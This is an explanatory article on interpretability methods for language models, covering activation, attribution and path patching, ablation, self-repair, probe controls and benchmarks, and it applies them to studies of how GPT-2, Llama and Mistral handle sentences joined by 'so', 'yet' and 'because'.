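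Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can make it hard to detect components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the John and Mary task. After word replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring one of these heads lowered it by 0.022, most of what was left, but Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if the drop was at least about 0.027. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

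The measure can even change where a fact appears to be. For the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The subject's last token seems to matter more than four times as much as its middle tokens when the experimenter replaces words and measures probability, but less than they do when the experimenter adds noise and measures the logit difference. So a claim that a model stores a fact "at the last token of the subject" depends partly on how the experimenter measured it.

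Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. The logit difference has the advantage of being unaffected by components that raise the logits of "write" and "read" equally, such as any that only make a verb more likely after "began to".

### From the residual stream to single heads

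Replacing the whole residual stream at one position is a coarse test, but it is likely to show an effect if the position matters. Replacing the output of a single attention head or MLP block is more specific, but the effect may be too small to notice if many components contribute to the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. *Week 5* of Northeastern University's interpretability course also teaches this approach.

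Replacing several adjacent layers together can exaggerate a weak result. Zhang and Nanda replaced windows of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, and the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of replacing the layers separately. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or replacing the window may stop corrupted information from passing through it. Either way, the result applies to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre.

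An experimenter can replace a head's output at every position at once to learn whether the head matters, then at one position at a time to learn where. The first step is uninformative for the residual stream, because replacing it at every position gives the later layers exactly what they received in the source run, so the effect is 1 whichever layer is patched.

### Reading a layer-by-position map

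Patching the residual stream at each layer and position produces a grid of effects, which researchers usually display as a heatmap. The table below shows such a grid for the "pen" and "book" sentences in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small, with layers numbered from 0. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Entering layer | "pen"/"book" | "," | "so" | "she" | "began" | "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
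| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The map leaves out "Lena found her" because the two prompts are identical through those words, so copying the activations there changes nothing.

The top row is equally predictable. Before layer 0, the prompts differ only in the vector for "pen" or "book", and copying that vector turns the base prompt into the source prompt. After the last layer, the model's prediction depends only on the vector for "to", so patching that vector would have to give an effect of 1. We learn nothing about this particular model from either result.

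At layer 6, most of the relevant information is still at the object, but by layer 9 most of it has reached "to". Only attention heads can move information between positions, so the next step would be to patch the individual heads of layers 6 to 8 at "to", which takes 36 runs.

A low number at "pen" in the later layers means that patching that position no longer changes the answer, usually because the heads that use the word have already read it from there. The activation may still encode the word. The numbers in a row need not add up to 1, because two positions could each carry enough information to change the answer, or the model might need both, and then patching either one alone would have no effect.

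The 0.22 at "so" shows that some information about the object has reached that position by layer 6. We can't conclude from this that the model uses "so" to link a cause to its effect, because the prompts differ only in the object and word association could produce the whole map.

Patching between the "and" versions of the two sentences gives a second map to compare with the first. If the same effect appears at "and", the model may simply gather information about the clause at that position, whatever the connective. If the effect appears only at "so", the connective affects how the model handles the object.

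The two maps should show unnormalised changes in the logit difference. Suppose changing "book" to "pen" raises the logit difference by 4 with "so" and by 3 with "and". Normalisation would put 1.00 in the top left corner of both maps and hide the extra effect of "so".

One pair of sentences also gives a noisy map. Averaging over many pairs makes it more reliable, but only if each column stands for the same role in every sentence, such as the object, the connective or the final token.

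### What a full search costs

Patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small takes 12 × 20 = 240 patched runs. Skipping the tokens before the first difference between the two prompts reduces the number of runs, and the map above needs only 12 × 6 = 72.

Patching single heads takes more runs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and Llama-3-8B has 1,024 (32 layers of 32). Testing each of Llama's heads at each of 20 positions takes 20,480 runs for one sentence pair and about two million for a hundred pairs. Testing individual neurons would take an unmanageable number of runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

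Memory is less of a problem if the experimenter saves only the activations they need. The residual stream in Llama-3-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position, and each number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision. Saving one vector per layer for 100 tokens takes 32 × 100 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 26 MB. The memory for attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, because every head has a weight for every pair of positions. They take about 20 MB for 100 tokens and about 8 GB for 2,000 tokens.

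### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without running each one. Let f(a) be the logit difference in the base run when one activation has the value a. Activation patching measures

f(a_source) − f(a_base)

If the change in the activation is small, f is close to a straight line over that distance. We can then use its slope at the base value, which is the first-order Taylor approximation:

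f(a_source) − f(a_base) ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∇f(a_base)

The gradient, ∇f, gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies each change by its slope and adds the results. If an activation has two numbers that change by 2 and −2, and their slopes are 0.5 and −0.3, the estimated effect is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Dividing by the gap of 4 between the source and base runs gives a normalised effect of 0.4.

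A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all activations. The search therefore needs one forward pass for each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda estimates that searching every head and position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL this way is about 30,000 times faster than using activation patching.

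The approximation fails when the change is large or the function bends sharply. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. One reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each component. Making the vector longer or shorter has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient in the vector's own direction is zero. Replacing the whole vector can change it a lot in that direction, and the estimate misses that part of the change.

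Attention causes a different problem. A head scores the tokens so far and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight near 0 or 1 hardly changes when the score changes slightly. Suppose a head at "to" gives "book" a score that corresponds to a weight of 0.001, and "pen" a score 10 points higher, which corresponds to a weight of 0.95. The slope at the low end is about 0.0009 per point, so the estimated rise in the weight is 0.009, about a hundredth of the true rise. Kramár and colleagues found many components in Pythia-12B that were missed in this way. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only what follows.

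They also describe how the estimate can fail when a component has two large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.8 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.2. If the estimate of the second part is 7 per cent too large, the estimated total is 0.004 and the component seems irrelevant. To fix this, they repeat the estimate many times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer so that the two parts no longer cancel.

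Missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because actual patching can rule out false positives later. Kramár and colleagues therefore first patch the components with the largest estimated effects, then patch random groups of the others to limit how much the estimates could have missed.

### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head, the change spreads to every later component that reads its output. Path patching restricts the change to one route. To test whether head A affects the answer through a later head B, the experimenter:

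1. caches the source run and the base run;
2. takes the input to B from the base run, subtracts A's output in the base run and adds A's output in the source run;
3. computes B's output from this altered input;
4. runs the base prompt again with B's new output in place, and records the logit difference.

The second step works because the residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can replace one component's contribution without changing the others. The components between A and B keep their base values, and only B responds to the change in A.

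Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish two arrangements of components A and B that look the same in ordinary patching. In one, A affects the answer only through B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens A's effect. Patching the direct path from A to the logits has no effect in the first arrangement and a clear effect in the second.

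Path patching could also be used to investigate the value of 0.22 at "so" in the illustrative map. Let A be a head that copies the object to the position of "so", and B a head at "to" that reads from that position. If patching the path from A to B makes "write" more likely, information about the pen reaches the prediction through the connective. Repeating the test with "and" in place of "so" would show whether this route depends on the causal wording.

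GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each later head has three separate inputs, so there are 28,512 paths to test for one sentence pair, not counting MLP blocks or positions. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply the gradient approximation to these connections instead, then remove the least important ones. They report better results than earlier automated methods, again using two forward passes and one backward pass. Bhattacharyya and Wein use the same approximation to rank the connections that matter in their "so" and "yet" sentences.

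## Checking that a located component matters

Suppose the map for "pen" and "book" identifies two attention heads, A and B, that carry information about the object to the final token. A large patching effect on one set of sentences supports only a narrow claim about these heads. The experimenter still has to test whether restoring their activations recovers the answer (sufficiency), whether removing them breaks it (necessity), whether the model can still do unrelated tasks without them (specificity), and whether these results hold for new templates, events and models (generality).

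### Restoring and removing two heads

The clean prompt is "pen", so restoring a head means copying its activation from the "pen" run into the "book" run, and removing it means copying its activation from the "book" run into the "pen" run. The table shows how much of the gap between the two runs each patch closes or opens under three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Restore one head | Restore both | Remove one head | Remove both |
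|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are required | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each head adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An experimenter who patches single heads in only one direction can therefore miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first two arrangements in the table to an OR gate and an AND gate. Nobody knows in advance which arrangement a model contains, so the safest approach is to run both tests and then patch the heads together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so experimenters test only pairs of candidates from the first search.

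Researchers call removal "ablation" and also do it by setting an activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and setting an activation to zero, like using Gaussian noise, can remove much more than the difference between "pen" and "book".

### Self-repair

A second head may also have very little effect until the first is removed. Researchers had seen such "backup heads" in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays.

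Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, averaged over 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of the original output.

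McGrath and colleagues then compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after the removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70 per cent of the loss. Their balance shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all the compensation came from the MLP blocks, so it would be misleading to say that other heads had taken over there.

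When the backup heads were discovered, the suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

If later layers compensate for 70 per cent of a removed layer's effect, removing a layer that adds 2.0 to a logit lowers the logit by only 0.6. So a small drop is poor evidence that a component was not involved. The experimenter can prevent this compensation by holding every later component at its original value during the removal. The 70 per cent figure comes from whole layers of one model on factual prompts, and a single head processing a causal sentence could behave quite differently.

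### Specificity and generality

A head that copies any noun to the final token would pass both the restoring and the removing test on the "pen" sentences. To rule this out, the experimenter removes heads A and B and tests the model on other tasks, such as verb agreement or, for a closer comparison, the "and" versions of the same sentences. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent with "so" and from 90 to 62 with "and", the heads matter but are not specific to causal wording. The verb agreement task has no "book" prompt, so the experimenter has to use a general replacement for it, such as the average activation.

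The easiest test of whether a finding generalizes is to put new nouns in an old template, followed by using new templates and then new kinds of event. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt, and probes that failed on text unlike their training data. Head 9 of layer 7 in one model does not correspond to head 9 of layer 7 in another, so to test a different model, the experimenter has to repeat the search and see whether heads with the same role turn up.

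### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

An activation usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. Let v be a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

a_patched = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

and everything at right angles to v keeps its base value. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training, adjusting it until the patch produces the desired answers.

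Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The output always equals x, and the information travels through h3. The unit h1 is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The unit h2 is dormant: it could change the output, but it is 0 for every input. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Patching h3 changes the output to 5, as expected. Now patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which leaves h3 alone:

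v · (5, 0, 5) − v · (1, 0, 1) = 4/√2

patched units = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The patch works, although h3 still has its base value. The difference in h1, which normally affects nothing, has switched on h2.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small when they looked for where the model represents the order of the two names in the John and Mary sentences. The MLP block in layer 8 has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden units have no effect on later computation. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

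| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, the single direction had a far larger effect than the whole activation, but lost most of that effect without its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation, so that comparison alone does not prove that a pathway is dormant.

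Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real inputs cause variation in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is h3, the correct direction in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the correct direction.

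That calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than 1. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and at that length the result is 5. The misleading direction, treated the same way, reduces to the same vector and also gives 5. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues still have a reason to distrust the check there.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a component is important if patching it reliably removes half the preference, even if the answer rarely changes. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply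 that such a direction may only produce one answer, and that researchers should test it on facts not used to train it.

In their own run, Wu and colleagues got the intended answer in about 70 per cent of cases by patching in the residual stream and 4 per cent by patching in the MLP block. The two groups therefore agree on where the information about name order is, but disagree about whether a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate counts as a discovery about the model. Such a pathway would mislead someone looking for a stored causal fact, who wants to explain what the model does with ordinary sentences.

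Abnormal activations also come from sources other than learned directions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites research that found them common in several kinds of patching. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if it is more than 2 units from the average normal one, on a scale that accounts for the spread of each number and the correlations between them. But by that formula, a normal activation with 768 numbers would typically be about √768, or 28, units away. A better threshold would be based on normal activations that were not used to fit the scale.

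### Information that is present but unused

A probe trained on h1 in the small network would recover x perfectly, even though h1 has no effect on the output. Language models can contain similar unused copies. A probe may also find information at a position after later heads have collected it, or read a direction that is only correlated with the one the model uses. During training, a representation could in principle form before later layers learn to use it.

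Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, claims to have observed this last case. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. From the first point on, probes read the target property almost perfectly. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding random directions.

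The design does not support the claim well. The largest effect was 0.016, but the noise level for the two largest models was about 0.03, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of that size in them. Xun reports no probe trained on shuffled labels, and near-perfect scores so early in training could come from the wording of the prompts. The "11 of 11" cases in which reading came before influence seem to have been selected for following that order. The study does illustrate that a direction that works well for a probe can work poorly for changing the output. This could also happen if the model used the same information along another direction.

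### Controls

Removing any two heads might damage the answer, so the experimenter should compare A and B with many random pairs from the same layers. A and B stand out if 30 of 1,000 random pairs do as much damage, but not if 300 do.

Patching from an unrelated prompt helps test whether an effect comes from the information a patch adds or only from the information it removes. Suppose the experimenter patches head A from "Lena found her hat, so she began to" into the "book" run. This removes information about the book, which may be enough to lower the logit of "read" and so raise the logit difference. If patching from the "hat" prompt raises the difference as much as patching from the "pen" prompt, there is no evidence that the head carried anything about pens.

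The usual control for probes is to shuffle the labels. One version gives each event word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe learns them almost as well as the real ones, its original score may show only that it can memorise words. Searches for matching activations need a similar control. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Repeating the search on a model with random weights shows how much of the match comes from the search itself.

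Selection can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, but noise gave the measured effects a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest would still be about 0.26 on average. The experimenter should therefore choose heads, layers and positions using one set of sentences and report their effects on another.

The reported effect needs a confidence interval, which the experimenter can calculate by repeatedly resampling the test data. If 100 sentence pairs come from ten templates, resampling whole templates is better, because sentences from the same template tend to give similar results. The choice of source prompt also adds variation. McGrath and colleagues found that results differed substantially between source prompts, so they averaged over several.

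### Which localisation methods work best

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them. To score a circuit, they left it intact, patched everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measured what fraction of the original logit difference remained. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and averaged the distance between this fraction and 1, so 0 is the best score. The table shows some results for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters).

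| Method | GPT-2 small, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, gradients at several points | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

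The best method overall was attribution patching of connections, with gradients averaged over several points between the two prompts. Averaging reduces the error from treating a curved function as a straight line. More surprisingly, exact patching did worse in Qwen-2.5 than attribution patching, which only approximates it. One possible reason is that exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching can also miss connections that matter only together, as with heads A and B, because it tests one connection at a time, but attribution patching has the same weakness.

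Whole components scored poorly partly because the benchmark counts each one as all of its outgoing connections. Circuits found with contrasting prompts scored better than circuits found with average activations, which is expected because the scoring also uses contrasting prompts.

A separate part of the benchmark tests methods for finding one step of a hypothesised algorithm, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For that step in Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), DAS gave the predicted output in 79 per cent of tests, averaged over layers. Selecting individual neurons scored 56 per cent, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into many rarely active features) 48 per cent, and patching the whole activation 43 per cent. No method did better than chance at finding the carried digit in Gemma-2's additions.

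Testing DAS on new examples guards against it memorising its training pairs. But the scores depend only on the model's outputs, so a dormant pathway that worked on the new examples would score just as well as the one the model normally uses. None of the benchmark's tasks uses causal sentences, so its ranking is only a starting point for choosing a method for them.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

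Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what they are claiming before choosing an experiment. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", and they accept that some authors may use such words loosely. Their argument implies the following requirements for heads A and B.

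| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The heads contain information about the pen | A probe that succeeds on new sentences and beats its controls |
| Changing the heads changes the answer | Patching, averaged over a stated set of prompts |
| The heads are enough to restore the answer | Restoring them in the "book" run |
| The model needed them for this sentence | The output for the same sentence without them, with a statement of what stays fixed |
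| They are the mechanism | Tests that rule out other routes to the same answer |
| They do the same job elsewhere | New templates, events and models |

Heimersheim and Nanda treat an activation as necessary if corrupting it breaks the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues are stricter. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and average effects cannot establish it. However, counterfactuals are unusually easy to test in a neural network because, as McGrath and colleagues note, researchers know every parameter and can run any intervention they like, including rerunning the same sentence with one head replaced.

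The result of removing a head can depend on whether its activation is replaced with zeros, an average or the "book" activation, and on whether later layers are allowed to compensate or are held fixed. A claim that a head is necessary should therefore include both choices.

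## Tracing sentences joined by because, so and yet

Three studies have traced how language models process two clauses joined by a connective. Lee and colleagues replaced words to turn sensible causal sentences into nonsense. Bhattacharyya and Wein swapped "so" for "yet". Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, swapped a wider range of connectives, including "because", "however" and "for example". The largest model studied has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

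### Attention between clauses in GPT-2 small

Lee and colleagues assumed that people understand a causal sentence by first noticing a cue such as "because" and then considering how the meanings of the two clauses are related. The researchers looked for both steps in GPT-2 small.

For the first step, they measured how much attention passes between the clauses. The attention mask lets only the later clause attend to the earlier one. In a "so" sentence the effect therefore attends to the cause, and in a "because" sentence the cause attends to the effect. For each head they calculated a proportion:

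P = attention from the second clause to the first / all attention in the sentence

The heads with the highest proportions were mostly in the first two or three layers. Heads that attended to the connective itself were more spread out, though somewhat concentrated in the early layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model handles causal syntax in those first layers.

The measure involves no intervention on the model, so it can't show that the output depends on this attention. A head can also score well without responding to the causal relation. Suppose each clause has five tokens, the connective has one, and a head spreads its attention evenly over every token so far. The fractions of attention from the second clause's five tokens to the first clause are then 5/7, 5/8, 5/9, 5/10 and 5/11, a total of 2.85. Each token's attention sums to 1, so the total over all 11 tokens is 11, and P is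 2.85 / 11, or 26 per cent.

Many of GPT-2's later heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the sentence. That alone could make the early layers stand out in any sentence with two clauses. Lee and colleagues wrote versions with "and", "while" and "but" that would have been a good check, but they do not discuss whether the pattern differs in those versions.

### Sensible and nonsensical sentences

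For the second step, Lee and colleagues patched activations between sensible sentences and their nonsensical versions, using five templates.

| Template | Sentences |
|---|---|
| John had to [ACTION] because he is going to the [LOCATION] | 6,225 |
| Jane will [ACTION] it because John is getting the [OBJECT] | 7,509 |
| Mary went to the [LOCATION] so she wants to [ACTION] | 4,843 |
| Nadia will be at the [LOCATION] so she will [ACTION] | 5,600 |
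| Sarah wanted to [ACTION] so Mark decided to get the [OBJECT] | 6,755 |

Patching each head's output at all positions had a large effect for only a few heads, in the middle and last layers. Of these, heads 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting from 0), 10.0 and 8.8 recurred in most templates. Patching the residual stream at the replaced word had its main effect in the early layers, as it would for any replaced word.

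Replacing a word also changes how plausible the sentence is in general, because "restaurant" makes "eat" more likely than "library" does, with or without a causal connective. Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they changed "we went shopping because we were bored" to end in "sleepy". They calculated the model's loss, a measure of how unexpected each token is, at every layer and saw the change there, but any unexpected word raises the loss. The patching templates have no versions with "and", so patching them cannot separate the causal relation from the ordinary association between places and activities.

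One of the templates reverses the causal relation. People usually go to a restaurant because they want to eat, but "Mary went to the restaurant so she wants to eat" presents the visit as the cause. A head that responds to this template as it does to the others is probably detecting the association between restaurants and eating.

Earlier research had linked all three heads to tasks that don't involve causes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) mapped how GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences. It found that head 10.0 copies the right name to the output and that head 11.2 is one of the backups that take over when the usual heads are missing. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists head 8.8 for a task with dates, in which the model should continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with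 a number above 32. According to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the attention heads in that task pass the start year to the final position, and MLP blocks then do the comparison.

These heads may therefore have the general function of carrying information about an earlier word to the position where the model predicts the next one. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) supports this for head 10.0. Its analysis of the model's weights suggests that each of the name-copying heads also implements many other relations between words. A general-purpose head could still carry causal information in a causal sentence, but we would expect it to appear in Lee and colleagues' results even if it carried only information about the word "restaurant".

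### "Able" and "unable" in Llama and Mistral

Bhattacharyya and Wein's study, published in July 2026, uses larger models and changes the connective while keeping the events the same. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ____ to pass the exam". They trained the probes on 130 pairs and tested them on 30. With no solved examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80, but the main experiments used four solved examples.

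Llama's errors suggest that it partly relies on a surface pattern. On sentences without "not", it chose "able" too often, so it found nearly all the cases where "able" was right and was usually correct when it did answer "unable". On sentences with "not", it chose "unable" too often. The word "not" seems to make the model favour "unable", even though "John did not study, yet he was" should lead to "able". Llama scored perfectly when the solved examples matched the test sentence, with "not" in both or in neither.

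Before patching, Bhattacharyya and Wein estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer using SHAP, which compares the output with and without particular words. "So" pushed the answer towards "able" when the verb was favourable, and "yet" did the same when the verb was unfavourable. They therefore patched at the connective, and also at the last token of the prompt, which comes after the whole sentence, including the blank, so its activations can reflect both clauses.

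| What they patched | At "so" or "yet" | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Changes the answer in some early to middle layers | Changes the answer in some later middle layers |
| Output of the whole layer | Changes the answer in early to middle layers | Answer flips near layer 15 |
| MLP output | Little effect | Little effect |

The early effect at the connective follows from the experiment's design, as does the top row of the "pen" and "book" map. The depth at which the effect disappears is more informative.

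Bhattacharyya and Wein infer that early and middle layers determine the answer and higher layers only pass it on, so swapping activations in the higher layers cannot reverse it. This can be true of the output of one attention layer, but not of the whole residual stream at the last token, because patching that stream after the final layer must reproduce the source run's answer. The flip near layer 15 therefore shows roughly when enough information has reached the last token to determine the answer, which is not necessarily when the model computed it.

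A similar shift happens in sentences with no causal connective. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching between prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text about an actor. Patches work at the changed noun in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers. From the same pattern for "so" and "yet", we can conclude that Llama moves the relevant information to the end of the prompt, as it must in any task of this kind.

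The weak MLP effects are easy to over-interpret. Bhattacharyya and Wein patched one MLP block at a time and plotted the change in probability, which can hide small effects when the model already strongly prefers one answer. More importantly, the MLP effects in factual recall appeared at the last token of the subject, and the nearest equivalent here is the verb "studied". They did not patch there, and doing so would have had no effect, because "studied" comes before the connective and has identical activations in both runs. Llama's MLP blocks could therefore store facts about studying and exams without affecting these results.

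They also compared each attention layer's output with the direction that separates "able" from "unable" in the final matrix. Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whichever answer was right, and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". A constant push cannot help the model tell the sentences apart. Layers 3 and 5 did respond to the sentence, but they seem to reflect its wording more than the answer, because sentences with "so" formed one group and sentences with "not" and "yet" formed another, although "able" was right in both.

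### What the negated sentences add

The main patching figures use only sentences with favourable verbs and no "not". In these two cells of the eight-cell design, the connective alone determines the answer, so an activation that carried information only about the connective would produce the same figures.

An appendix goes some way towards fixing this. There the connective is the same in both runs, and only "not" differs:

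- from "John did not study, yet he was" (able) into "John studied, yet he was" (unable)
- from "John studied, so he was" (able) into "John did not study, so he was" (unable)

A patch at "yet" now copies activations from one "yet" to another, so its effect cannot come from changing the connective. Bhattacharyya and Wein report results similar to those in the main figures, but these results show something more interesting. By the early to middle layers, the activations at the connective contain some information about the clause before it, and this information affects the answer.

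What it has gathered is less clear. It could be the sentiment of the clause, the fact that the clause contains "not", or the finished answer. All the verbs are still favourable, so a model could get every sentence right by starting from "able" and switching once for "yet" and once for "not". The study includes unfavourable verbs such as "breaks rules", but does not use them for patching. A patch from "John did indeed panic, yet" into "John did indeed study, yet" would have tested whether the verb's meaning reaches the connective as well. (The captions of the two appendix figures also list the same source and base sentences, although the second is supposed to show cases where "able" is right, so it is hard to know which direction it shows.)

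### Probes for sentiment and answers

The probes come closer to the meaning of the clause. Bhattacharyya and Wein trained a probe for every head to predict the answer, the verb's sentiment, or the sentiment of the whole clause, including the effect of "not".

At the connective, the heads that best predicted the answer were mostly in layers 8 to 16, but heads 12 and 20 in layer 3 were already almost perfect. Heads from about layer 5 to layer 15 did well on both kinds of sentiment. At the last token, most heads after layer 11 predicted the answer accurately, and several in layers 13 and 14 were close to perfect.

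The layer 3 result would be remarkable if the sentences covered all eight combinations of connective, verb and "not", because a probe would then need all three cues to beat chance, and layer 3 is early for the model to have combined them. The result would be less impressive if the sentences used only favourable verbs and no "not", since the probe would only have to distinguish "so" from "yet".

Bhattacharyya and Wein also mention several heads in layers 6 and 7 with an accuracy above 0.5, the score expected from guessing when the answers are balanced. If none of 1,024 heads contained any information, the best would still score about 70 per cent on 60 test sentences by luck. The near-perfect heads score well above this, but luck could explain the heads that are merely above average.

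In their conference poster, Bhattacharyya and Wein write that "semantic concepts guide predictions". The probes show that clause sentiment is present at the connective, and the patches from the negated sentences show that some information about the clause affects the prediction there. Nobody has yet changed the sentiment direction alone to test whether that information is sentiment.

### Which connections the prompts share

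To see how information travels between components, Bhattacharyya and Wein used attribution patching, with gradients averaged over several points, to select the 1,000 most important connections in each condition. They then compared pairs of conditions by counting the connections they shared.

| Conditions compared | Shared connections |
|---|---|
| No solved examples and some solved examples, favourable verbs | 51% |
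| No solved examples and some solved examples, unfavourable verbs | 33.9% |
| Favourable and unfavourable verbs, no solved examples | 60.8% |
| Favourable and unfavourable verbs, two solved examples per class | 79.4% |

These figures are far above chance. Llama has more than 500,000 connections between its components, so two random selections of 1,000 would share about two at most.

Bhattacharyya and Wein interpret the 51 per cent as a stable core of connections. But adding solved examples changed the set more than switching to verbs that reverse the right answer did. Much of what the method selects therefore depends on the format of the prompt. The 79.4 per cent may be high partly because both prompts contain solved examples that the model has to read. Running the same selection on a task with no causal content, such as verb agreement in the same format, would show how many of the shared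 connections relate to "so" and "yet".

### Circuits for thirteen discourse relations

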